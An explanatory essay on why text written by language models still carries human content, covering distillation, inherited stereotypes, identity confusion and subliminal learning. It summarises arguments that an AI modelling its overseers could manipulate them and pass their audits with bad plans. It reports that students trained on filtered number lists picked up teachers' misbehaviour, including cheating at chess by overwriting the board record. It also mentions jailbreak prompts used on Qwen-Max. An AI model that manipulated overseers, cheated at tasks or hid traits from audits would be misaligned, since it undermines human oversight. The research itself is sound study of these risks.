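# Why text generated by language models is not human-free training data

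## What human-free training data means and why some researchers want it

Training data for an AI system is human-free if none of its content depends on human-written text, either directly or through another model that learned from such text. Developers usually train language systems on books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, then adjust the systems' behaviour with examples and ratings that people supply. A few researchers would like to build systems without this human data, some because they expect a system that knows little about people to be safer, others because they want to learn what the data contributes.

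Developers now train new models on text that older models wrote, mostly because good web text is scarce and much of it is under copyright. Although no person typed this text, it does not serve the purpose of researchers who want human-free data, because the older models learned to write from people.

### How a language model learns to write

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or symbols. At each position in a sequence x₁, x₂, …, the network assigns a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was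 one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

Developers call the first and largest stage of this training "pretraining", and it normally starts from random weights. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explain why a network learns so much from learning to continue text. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, it needs some version of the long multiplication procedure. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job himself, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. The researchers call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

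A pretrained model continues documents, which is not yet what users want. In later stages, called fine-tuning and post-training, developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines the assistant, one of many personas the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

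The same network generates text. A program feeds it an opening, draws the next token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends that token and runs the network again. The output is a sequence of tokens like any other, so a developer can use it to train a second model. The first model is then called the teacher and the second the student.

Two common ways to get training text from a teacher model are to have it rephrase existing text and to have it write textbooks. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model for both. For rephrasing, the researchers gave the model web pages of up to 2,000 tokens and asked it to rewrite them in clear, well-organised English like Wikipedia's. For textbooks, the model wrote chapters of about 450 tokens from only an outline, often with exercises and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) traces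 the practice to *TinyStories*, a 2023 project in which Eldan and Li prompted large language models for text to train small models from scratch. Microsoft's Phi models and the open Cosmopedia corpus followed. By 2025, large developers were spending heavily on rephrased text, and OpenAI had singled out synthetic data as important to GPT-5.

### Three claims in one word

"Human-free" may mean that a training set contains no documents written by people. It may also mean, more strictly, that no model trained on human text was used at any stage of producing the set, or that no human choice shaped the pipeline at all. Model-written text can meet the first definition. A set of stories that a language model wrote on request contains no human documents, but the model generated every sentence from probabilities fitted to human writing.

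*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at Pleias and several European universities, is a useful example because it documents its pipeline unusually well. The researchers trained a family of models from scratch on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that they describe as synthetic-only. They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write questions about passages from those articles, and fine-tuned a second model, guided by examples from a leading language model, to write answers that show their reasoning. Then they ran both models over every passage a hundred times. The results would appeal to anyone who wants a replacement for web text. The Pleias models trail Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones, but they trained on at least 80 times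 fewer tokens.

Human writing nevertheless determines what is in SYNTH. When the researchers asked their largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects from outside the starting articles, it declined to answer for 67% of them, against 20% for subjects inside, and the precision of its answers fell from 82% to 62%. The student's knowledge comes from what certain Wikipedia contributors wrote, and the researchers note that the selection favours what matters to English-speaking contributors. The models that generated the text had also learned from human writing. Even the claim about documents holds only loosely, since one type of exercise in the corpus includes up to ten retrieved passages, and the student probably sees some encyclopedia text word for word. The team also used a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, to build its main models' tokenizer, the program that cuts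 text into tokens. *It's All Training* presents the grounding in Wikipedia as a strength, and "synthetic-only" is an accurate description as long as it isn't taken to mean "human-free".

That reading is an easy mistake to make, because the usual phrases leave out how the model was first trained. For example, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model improves by practising on its own questions, and states the aim as using "no initial data at all". The phrase is true of the practice stage, but the model has already been pretrained by then.

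Every training pipeline involves human choices. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed rule, can generate endless sequences of symbols without using any text. But someone still chooses the rule, the size of the grid, how cells are converted into tokens, the design of the network and when to stop training. Such choices can leak some information about people, through the tasks that designers select and through repeated debugging. However, if any human choice disqualified a dataset, no dataset would count as human-free.

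Data are therefore best defined as human-free if their content depends on no human-written material, either directly or through a model trained on it. Procedural data, which an explicit algorithm produces without any trained model, can meet this definition. Text from a language model trained on human text cannot, and neither can text from any later model trained on that output. Both kinds of data are commonly called "synthetic data", so the label does not establish whether data are human-free.

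### The safety case

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the best-known argument for keeping information about people out of AI systems in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post from early 2019. Kumar was then at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does theoretical research on AI safety. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. They use "human model" to mean anything in a system that predicts or imitates what people approve of, what they say they want, or how they think and behave.

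In their main example, engineers ask an AGI system to design mass transit for a new city. They are not sure the system is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data for a made-up city, then on stranger data to see whether it still works. Each time it returns a sensible-looking plan, with metrics and supporting arguments. Should they now run it on the real city and build what it proposes?

Kumar and Garrabrant answer that this depends on whether the system models people. The engineers can only check whether a plan looks good to them, and a bad plan can look good. As an invented example, suppose that half of the system's plans are good and that engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows about transit but nothing about engineers, perhaps 10% of its bad plans are also approved, so nine in ten approved plans are good. If it also knows what engineers find convincing and has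 learned to supply it, perhaps 60% of its bad plans are approved. Only six in ten approved plans are then good, although the engineers judge as before. In the post's terms, modelling people makes the audit less independent because it raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that checks them (the amount that one reveals about the other). Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject.

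The argument applies to every stage of training. A developer who pretrained a network on cellular automata and then fine-tuned it on human ratings would reintroduce approval as the objective and lose much of the independence gained from the unusual pretraining.

A related worry is manipulation. A good psychological model of its operators helps an AI system hide its activity, break into a secure system or persuade them, because it can infer what mistakes they will make and what they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human modelling lies "very close to human manipulation in design space". Garrabrant later made this more precise in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, whose transcript was published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He thought that, with years of work, people might learn to distinguish a network that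 is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a network that models humans in order to help them from one that does so in order to manipulate them. If a system is not supposed to think about people at all, its overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as an alarm. Garrabrant came to regard this as the strongest reason for avoiding human models, though it does not appear in the 2019 post.

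The third argument concerns ordinary mistakes. A first AGI system may differ from its design because somebody misunderstood the theory or made a coding error, so designers should want every system close to the intended one to be tolerable too. Suppose a sign error makes a system pursue the reverse of its objective. The outcome may be harmless if the objective was solving puzzles, but if it was an accurate encoding of what people value, the system now works towards what people most want to avoid. An accurate encoding also gives outsiders something to threaten, if they can gain by putting pressure on the system. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes become more likely when the system contains the information those outcomes depend on. They add two more speculative concerns, that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to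 predict agents might give rise to agents within itself, a risk they consider only slightly increased.

All of this is about what a system contains, and the post discusses training data only near its end. It suggests that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment, a world that a program builds by rule, seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. This is a judgement, not an experimental result. The post doesn't consider text written by language models, which was not yet a serious source of training data in 2019. But its reasoning applies to that text as it does to human text, because a student that must predict the story of Linda and David has to follow what they both want, whether a person or a model wrote it.

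### The scientific case

Human-free data would also help researchers find out which behaviours of AI systems come from human text. Marks and colleagues collect examples that look inherited. A Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did. The researchers know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward displays of emotion, and they trace such behaviour to the people who appear in the pretraining text.

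That explanation is plausible, but all of these models were pretrained on human text, so there is no model without such pretraining to compare them with. The closest example in their essay is a set of networks that learned chess, shogi and Go from random weights without human demonstrations. Any goal-directed behaviour in such a network cannot come from a persona, because the network was not trained on any text about people. But a Go program does not hold conversations, so it cannot show which of a chatbot's habits would disappear without human text.

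A proper control would be a model with comparable abilities whose training data have no human source at any stage, including the training of any model that generated them. Using a model trained on a language model's text would ruin the experiment. It might well write about its ancestors too, and an experimenter who had checked only for human documents would wrongly attribute the habit to the network's design or the training method.

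Other researchers study the question in ordinary training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) asks which kinds of data lead to which behaviours, and tries to predict unintended behaviours before training begins. It notes that earlier work mostly traced outputs back to their sources or selected data to produce a desired result. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training a model on human preferences does not by itself make its behaviour more human-like and can make it less so. Fine-tuning on responses written by people made the output harder to tell from human writing in all four of the paper's comparisons. So it matters what sort of human input a model receives and at which stage. These experiments vary only the last stage of training, on models already trained on a great deal of human text, so they do not measure what pretraining contributes.

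### What speaks against it

Shah's main objection to Garrabrant is that avoiding human models means giving up a good deal of human oversight. In a comment below the transcript that Bensinger published, he says that a system whose reasoning people oversee will probably learn about those people in order to satisfy them, and that such oversight could make the system much safer. The two men narrowed this objection to a distinction between feedback on results and feedback on process. Feedback on results, such as whether a proof checks or a bridge stands, can be almost free of information about people. Feedback on whether the system reached its answer in an acceptable way draws on human ideas of good reasoning and carries them into the system. Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation and had started with a stronger claim, but he still wanted feedback on process.

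Garrabrant answered that each route has its own danger. A system that learns from people how to reason is hard to check for manipulation. A system that has to discover how to reason by itself, through something like artificial evolution, may reason in ways that nobody understands. He did not claim to know which is worse and wanted work on both, especially because so few people worked on systems without human models. He saw a small but not negligible chance that such systems could be enough to secure a good future. Shah put the odds of success for the route through human feedback more than a hundred times higher. Shah also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. One slightly more capable than humans might be safer for not knowing about them, but a vastly more capable one with its own goals could quickly learn what it needed from the world around it.

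Shah also thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on what its developers ask it to do, and less on where the feedback comes from. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever the training method. Human-free pretraining would do little to limit how much a system models people if it then had to learn to sell insurance. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes the idea of confining AI to technical subjects under the name "STEM AI".

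Kumar and Garrabrant had already asked what a system without human models would be good for. Even if it could prove theorems superbly or manufacture objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to turn that ability into a better future, and the system has no information about what people would count as better. Written-out objectives tend to omit things that people care about, which is one reason researchers have systems learn from human preferences. Systems without human models may also struggle to compete, since copying aspects of human thought may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. The success of language models since 2019 has strengthened that doubt, because a developer who avoids human text gives up the material from which the most capable general systems have learned.

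The authors did not consider their arguments decisive, but they concluded that a project should decide early whether to model people. To the extent that modeling people is a good idea, it needs to be done very well, and to the extent that it is a bad idea, it is best not done at all. A developer who trains on model-written text in the belief that it is human-free does neither, because the system still learns about people and nobody has taken care over what it learns.

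## What a language model passes on when it writes training text

A student model learns about people from a teacher model's text because training pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities, which the teacher learned from human writing. Deriving this also shows what would have to be true for a model's text to be free of human content.

### Why the student ends up with the teacher's probabilities

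Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that the purpose of a language model is to approximate the distribution of texts that people produce. Nobody can write that distribution down, so developers minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of the penalty −log p over a very large sample of human text.

Now let the teacher write the sample. Call its distribution over texts T and the student's S. The student's average penalty is

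H(T, S) = −Σ T(x) log S(x) = H(T) + KL(T ‖ S),

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. H(T) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, and nothing the student learns can change it. KL(T ‖ S), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ T(x) log(T(x)/S(x)). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the student can lower its penalty only by moving closer to the teacher. The distribution of human text does not appear in the formula, but T is an approximation to it.

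Suppose that a teacher model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 85% of the time and "he" 15% of the time. A developer draws 10,000 of these sentences and trains a student model on them from random weights. The student's average penalty at the pronoun is 0.69 if it gives each pronoun a probability of one half, 0.49 if it gives "she" 95%, and 0.42, the minimum, if it gives "she" 85%. The student therefore settles on the frequency in the sample, which has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. It has learned how strongly the teacher associates nurses with women from sentences that no person wrote.

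Real pipelines differ from this in ways that change the number. Developers often generate text at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which turns 85% into 97%, and the student then learns 97%. Prompts also change the number, because the student approximates the teacher's text under whatever prompts the developer used, and a developer who asks for stories about male nurses will get more of them. A small student also cannot match a large teacher exactly. But the student would end up with no association between nurses and women only if it did not learn from its data, or if the developer knew about the association and cancelled it.

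### An upper limit that is not zero

The steps form a chain from human text to teacher, from teacher to data and from data to student. If each step depends on the earlier ones only through the step just before it, mathematicians call this a Markov chain, and a result known as the data-processing inequality applies:

I(human text; student) ≤ I(human text; data) ≤ I(human text; teacher),

where I is mutual information. The student cannot know more about human text than its training data reveal, and the data cannot reveal more than the teacher had absorbed.

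The inequality means that the information cannot increase from step to step, but it does not determine how much of it the student loses. Suppose someone does not know whether the writers of some language use "she" for nurses 85% of the time or 15% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. That is one bit of uncertainty. A single sentence about a nurse from a faithful teacher removes about 0.39 bits of it on average, and ten such sentences remove about 0.98. A training set contains millions of sentences, so hardly any information about common associations like this one is lost.

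The output of a cellular automaton, by contrast, depends only on its rule and its random starting cells, so it is the same whatever people have written about nurses. Given the generating program, the mutual information between this output and human text is zero, and by the inequality it is also zero for any student trained only on this output. This does not show whether such output can teach a network anything useful.

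Most pipelines also have direct routes from people to the student, which the chain leaves out. A rephrased web page keeps much of what the original author wrote. To generate the SYNTH corpus from Wikipedia articles, the Pleias researchers gave the teacher a human-written passage for each question. In these cases, the teacher's own knowledge is only part of what reaches the student.

Text written by a model mostly loses what was rare in the human text. If a teacher model uses a phrase once in 100,000 texts, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 texts will not contain it, in which case a student model cannot learn it from that sample. These omissions accumulate over several generations of models trained on each other's output, and researchers call the result model collapse. The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*,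 which draws on more than 1,000 trained models, reports that pretraining on model-written textbooks alone gave notably higher loss on many kinds of text, and that mixtures containing such textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. Rephrased web text caused no such decline. Even where collapse occurs, it cannot be relied on to remove the human content, because the most common associations disappear last.

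### Concepts

The clearest evidence that model-written text passes on concepts comes from models trained on little else. Microsoft trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, mostly on model-written textbooks, and it matched the scores of much larger models. The Cosmopedia project then reproduced the method publicly. According to *It's All Training*, both projects relied on a single template, the textbook, which limited the variety of the text, and later Phi models went back to including selected web pages.

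The Pleias models are more recent, and their developers tested them in more detail. The smallest, Monad, has 56 million parameters, and even its tokenizer was built from the English part of SYNTH instead of from human documents. The developers asked Monad and several larger models about 500 subjects from the starting articles, used another language model to split each reply into single claims, and compared the claims with the Wikipedia article. The article supported 16% of Monad's claims, contradicted 22%, and did not settle the rest. It supported 42% of the claims made by the version with 600 million parameters and contradicted 11%. Both models began as random numbers, and everything they could state correctly about a person or a place had reached them through text that other models generated.

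The team trained two more copies of the 600-million-parameter network, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational documents from the web. Neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers had fine-tuned it on conversations and sample questions. The SYNTH model needed no such stage, because its training text already consisted largely of questions and helpful answers. A teacher model therefore passes on both what it learned in pretraining and what its developers taught it, with human examples and ratings, about what a good answer looks like. For anyone who accepts the safety case, this makes the teacher's text worse than ordinary web text in one respect, because Kumar and Garrabrant specifically wanted to keep information about what people approve of out of the training data.

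### Stereotypes

Concepts learned from text come with the associations that people attach to them. Resnik illustrates this with three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States today: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first follows from the meaning of the word, while the other two just happen to be true. Nobody minds if a person or a machine relies on the second, but it would be rude to use the third to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. The training objective of a network that learns from word frequencies does not distinguish between the three.

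Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. He takes this position to provoke discussion, and it goes further than his example supports. He grants that a model can explain the difference when asked and can give less biased answers, but he cites research in which models that spoke well of African Americans when asked directly still showed prejudice against their dialect. A weaker claim is enough for the question of inheritance, and it is hard to dispute. A student that learns how often "nurse" appears near "hospital" also learns, in the same way, how often it appears near "she".

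Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the result "bias inheritance" in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They fine-tuned language models on real and model-written data mixed in varying proportions, and found that inherited bias harmed performance on classification and writing tasks directly related to that bias. They also tried three remedies, whose effects varied by task and type of bias. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem is hard to correct.

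Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) followed one bias over several rounds of training in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies, each continuing the first 30 tokens of a human one, and trained it on these new biographies. They repeated this five times.

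The bias test used human biographies the model had not seen. For each one, the model chose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap was the average, across professions, of the squared difference between the model's success rates for men and for women. It was 10.3 for the original model, 13.2 after training on the human biographies and 19.4 after five rounds of training on the model's own biographies. The model became better at recognising female nurses relative to male nurses, and male professors relative to female professors. The gap still rose to 17.9 when each round started from the same weights, so that only the text carried anything over from one round to the next.

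These figures show that training on model-written text can strengthen a stereotype. But every model in the experiment had already been pretrained on human writing, so we can't tell how much of the stereotype a student would pick up from such text alone. The model also wrote only part of each biography, about half of the text when the openings were 30 tokens long.

The trend was also uneven. When the researchers instead showed the model three human examples and had it write whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, had fallen from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines, and the first round supports this, since the gap widened while MMLU scores barely changed. They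 also point out that the model was getting better at predicting text, but this is weaker evidence because they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's own output tends to be easier to predict than human writing.

### Favourite numbers

Some inherited preferences are convenient to study because they concern nothing important. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) examined how language models answer when asked for a random number. For 18 families of small open models, Ansari computed the probability of every possible answer directly from the network, including the probability that the model stops after giving it. Earlier researchers had asked the same question many times and counted the replies.

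For numbers from 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of the 33 tests on models tuned to follow instructions and in 11 of the 16 tests on models with pretraining only. People also favour 7. Ansari cites the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who combined their own survey of passers-by with three earlier studies and found that 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number between 0 and 9. They suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, and that 7 seems spontaneous because it is not an endpoint, the midpoint, an even number or a multiple of three.

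For numbers up to 100, the tuned models' most common favourite was 42, which led in 13 of the 33 tests, followed by 73 in six. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) had found earlier that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. It compares this with an online poll of 200,000 people, who tended to choose numbers containing a 7, such as 37, 73 and 77, and concludes that the models pass on human preferences. The number 42 doesn't fit that pattern, but it is the joke answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The models may have picked it up from writing that refers to the book, though neither study tests this.

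Ansari is more cautious about the human parallel, and some of his results support that caution. Tuned models almost never choose multiples of ten, while models with only pretraining choose them about as often as chance predicts. He found no similar pattern in the work of Kubovy and Psotka, though multiples of ten were also the least popular choices in the online poll. If the models learned this avoidance from people, they did so after pretraining, from data their developers have not published, so Ansari could not check.

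Other preferences seem to belong to a single model. Asked for a number from 1 to 30 with the start of the reply already filled in, the tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-4b answers 17 with more than 99.9% probability, although the pretrained version has no preference for 17. The pretrained version of Qwen3-1.7B is most likely to answer 17, but the tuned version nearly always answers 15. A student trained on 10,000 such answers from the tuned Gemma model would learn to answer 17 almost every time, just as it learned the pronoun. A student therefore inherits its teacher's peculiarities along with human habits, and a developer cannot easily tell them apart from the text alone.

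### Characters and borrowed names

A teacher can also pass on a persona, and the SYNTH developers did this on purpose. They expected a model trained only on confident answers to answer everything, so they designed a fifth of the questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. As a result, their largest model mostly declined to answer questions on subjects outside the starting articles, while a comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time. They also included documents that describe the model itself, since a network has to learn even its own name from text.

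A model sometimes learns the wrong name for itself. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a 2025 paper on how much developers train their models on the output of other companies' models, describes conversations with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. The researchers used jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's restrictions. The model repeatedly said it would not role-play and then identified itself as Claude. The researchers infer that it had absorbed much of Claude's safety training as well as the name.

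In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 newer models for the same kind of confusion. They used twelve prompts that ask about a model's origin indirectly, for example by inviting it to complete the text of a museum exhibit about itself. They held ten conversations per prompt, with up to three follow-up questions in each. The Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5 directly gave a false identity in 82% of its conversations, and Qwen3.5-Plus did so in 74%. The rate was close to zero for GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B. When models named the wrong developer, it was mostly Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

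Krishna and Jain describe their evidence as correlational and do not claim that MiniMax and Alibaba trained their models on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers. Several of their prompts encourage the model to play along with a story, and another language model judged all of the replies. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* notes that public web pages now contain a great many conversations with chatbots. A model that is genuinely mistaken about its identity may therefore have learned another model's name from the web, without its developer ever having used that model as a teacher. This difference matters a good deal if one company is accusing another of copying, but it hardly matters for a human-free pipeline, since the training text derives from human writing in both cases.

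A correct name proves even less. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials. Developers can also reduce false identity claims quickly. In the STEMMA tests, the rate of such claims fell from 61% to 11% between Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 and its successor, K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. Krishna and Jain suspect that better training on identity caused these drops. Microsoft openly relied on text from GPT models to train Phi-4, yet Phi-4 did not have the highest rate of identity confusion in the 2025 tests, apparently because its developers had carefully selected the data about identity.

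Using another model's name is only one sign of borrowing. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several others, including a model that refers users to another company's documentation or claims abilities that only another model has. Deleting every mention of Claude from a training set does not remove Claude's way of refusing requests, and some traits can pass through data that never mentions them.

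### What checking and computation add

Model-written text can contain things that no person wrote. A model may work on a problem for hours and find a new proof, which a program can then verify. Developers routinely generate many solutions, test them and keep only the ones that pass. If such text contains knowledge that people did not have, it may seem odd to call it second-hand human data.

The new knowledge is real, and the data-processing inequality does not rule it out, because it limits what a student can learn about human text, not what it can learn about arithmetic. SYNTH's developers made some of its exercises from about 3,000 existing problem templates by changing the numbers at random and recomputing the solutions. Many of the resulting sums have probably never appeared in a book, and their answers are right because of the rules of arithmetic, not because of anything people wrote.

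Checking a model's answers doesn't remove what the model inherited from human text. Suppose a teacher model writes 10,000 exercises about a nurse's working hours, uses "she" in 85% of them and gets 60% of the answers right. A program recalculates each answer and discards the exercises with mistakes. If mistakes are equally common with either pronoun, about 5,100 of the 6,000 remaining exercises still use "she", because the program checks only the arithmetic. The exercises are also still about nurses, shifts and hours, concepts the model learned from people.

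Even strict selection leaves most of the wording and method of a solution to the teacher's habits. If a checker accepts only one solution in 1,000, the distribution of accepted solutions differs from the teacher's by log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, in KL divergence. By comparison, a solution of 300 tokens at two bits of entropy per token involves about 600 bits of choices. Many rounds of selection and retraining can move a model much further, but they also start from the teacher's habits.

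Some checks bring in more human material. Teacher models make factual errors, which student models can learn. To limit this, the SYNTH developers based each answer on a Wikipedia passage. That is sensible if the aim is an accurate model, but people wrote those passages, so the pipeline is even further from being human-free.

Developers can remove an inherited association with a check designed to find it, but few seem to check so specifically. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 specialists in responsible AI. The builders used models to write training data at nearly every stage of their work. They struggled to get the models to depict members of under-represented groups accurately, and to define what makes such data good. They said most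 of their checking was "spot-checking" or "eyeballing".

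## What filtering model-written text removes and what it leaves

A developer who knows that a teacher model passes on stereotypes and characters may still want to use it to generate training data, but restrict what it writes. Lists of three-digit numbers contain no descriptions of people and no tone of voice, and a short program can check that a file contains only digits and commas. Limiting the teacher to computer code or neutral paraphrases is a looser restriction of the same kind. Since 2025, several teams have shown that data can pass such a filter and still give a student model its teacher's preferences. The teams disagree about how robust the effect is, and nearly all of their student models had already been trained on a great deal of human text.

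### Owls in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) described the effect. The researchers told a language model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, then asked it to continue short lists of random numbers with up to ten more values of at most three digits. A program discarded every answer that contained anything else. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked this student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), which extended the work, reports that students trained this way chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model.

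The filter had worked, since the lists contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning, meaning that a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They also found it in computer code and in worked solutions to mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly in general, its number lists made the student behave badly too. But Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

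Dubiński and colleagues then tested traits more complicated than a favourite animal. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27% to 98%. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions, and the researchers removed all prompts and answers with words about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the rest counted correctly 44% of the time. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 27%. The student's accuracy reached 60% when the researchers fine-tuned only the attention layers of the teacher and student, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another.

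Another teacher in the same study answered in French if a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Its student learned only from number lists, with the teacher's probabilities as targets, and answered 23.5% of questions with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. A third teacher cheated at chess against a computer, for example by overwriting the record of the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In each case, the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

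### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

Training a student model to match a teacher's outputs moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from the same weights, it moves the student's weights towards the teacher's as well. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, and proving a simplified version takes only a few lines.

Let both models start from weights θ₀, and suppose that fine-tuning has moved the teacher by a small amount d, to θ₀ + d. On any given input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the original model's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step changes its weights by

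s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative, and is positive whenever Jd is not zero. The input can be a list of numbers or anything else on which the two models' outputs differ. If the student starts from other weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's mostly reflects how the two networks differ in general, and nothing guarantees an overlap with d. The argument covers a single small step and does not determine how much any particular behaviour will change.

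*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats a small demonstration of this from the original work. The teacher is a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that play no part in its training. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to reproduce the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits even though it never receives a label or an image of a digit.

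The explanation is different for the owl teacher, because an instruction does not change a model's weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. They measured this "steering vector" by comparing the activations with and without the instruction. Students acquired almost none of the preference from lists the teacher wrote with the vector removed, but they did acquire it when the teacher was given only the vector and no instruction. Fine-tuning had given the students a similar vector, which changed their answers about animals as well as their numbers. But a single vector does not explain everything. The best one Dubiński and colleagues could construct for counting letters reached 49%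 accuracy, against 60% for their best student.

A student can pick up a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher was given. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much the student's probability of every possible answer rose. A teacher told to love emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher was told to prefer. An auditor who asked such a student only about emerald would underestimate what it had picked up. Related traits still rose together when Zhao and Zhong replaced the numbers in the training data with the symbols of chemical elements, and then with 100 randomly chosen tokens, so the tokens that carry a trait don't need to have any particular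 meaning.

### Number frequencies

If a list of numbers carries a preference for dogs, the signal might be in their order, their relation to the prompt, or how often each one occurs. Suppose a teacher model that prefers dogs writes 417 in 0.12% of positions instead of 0.10%. Among 100,000 numbers, 417 then appears about 120 times instead of 100. That is only two standard deviations above the expected count, and no reader would notice it, but a student model adjusts to the frequencies of all thousand numbers at once.

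Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number frequencies alone can pass on a teacher model's preference. They worked mostly with Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. They fine-tuned a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with "dog", had it continue number lists, and kept 10,000 lists that passed a format check. They counted how often each value occurred as the first number in these lists. They then took lists written by the original model, which had no special preference, and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new lists preserved the teacher's frequencies, but each number was independent of the prompt and of its neighbours.

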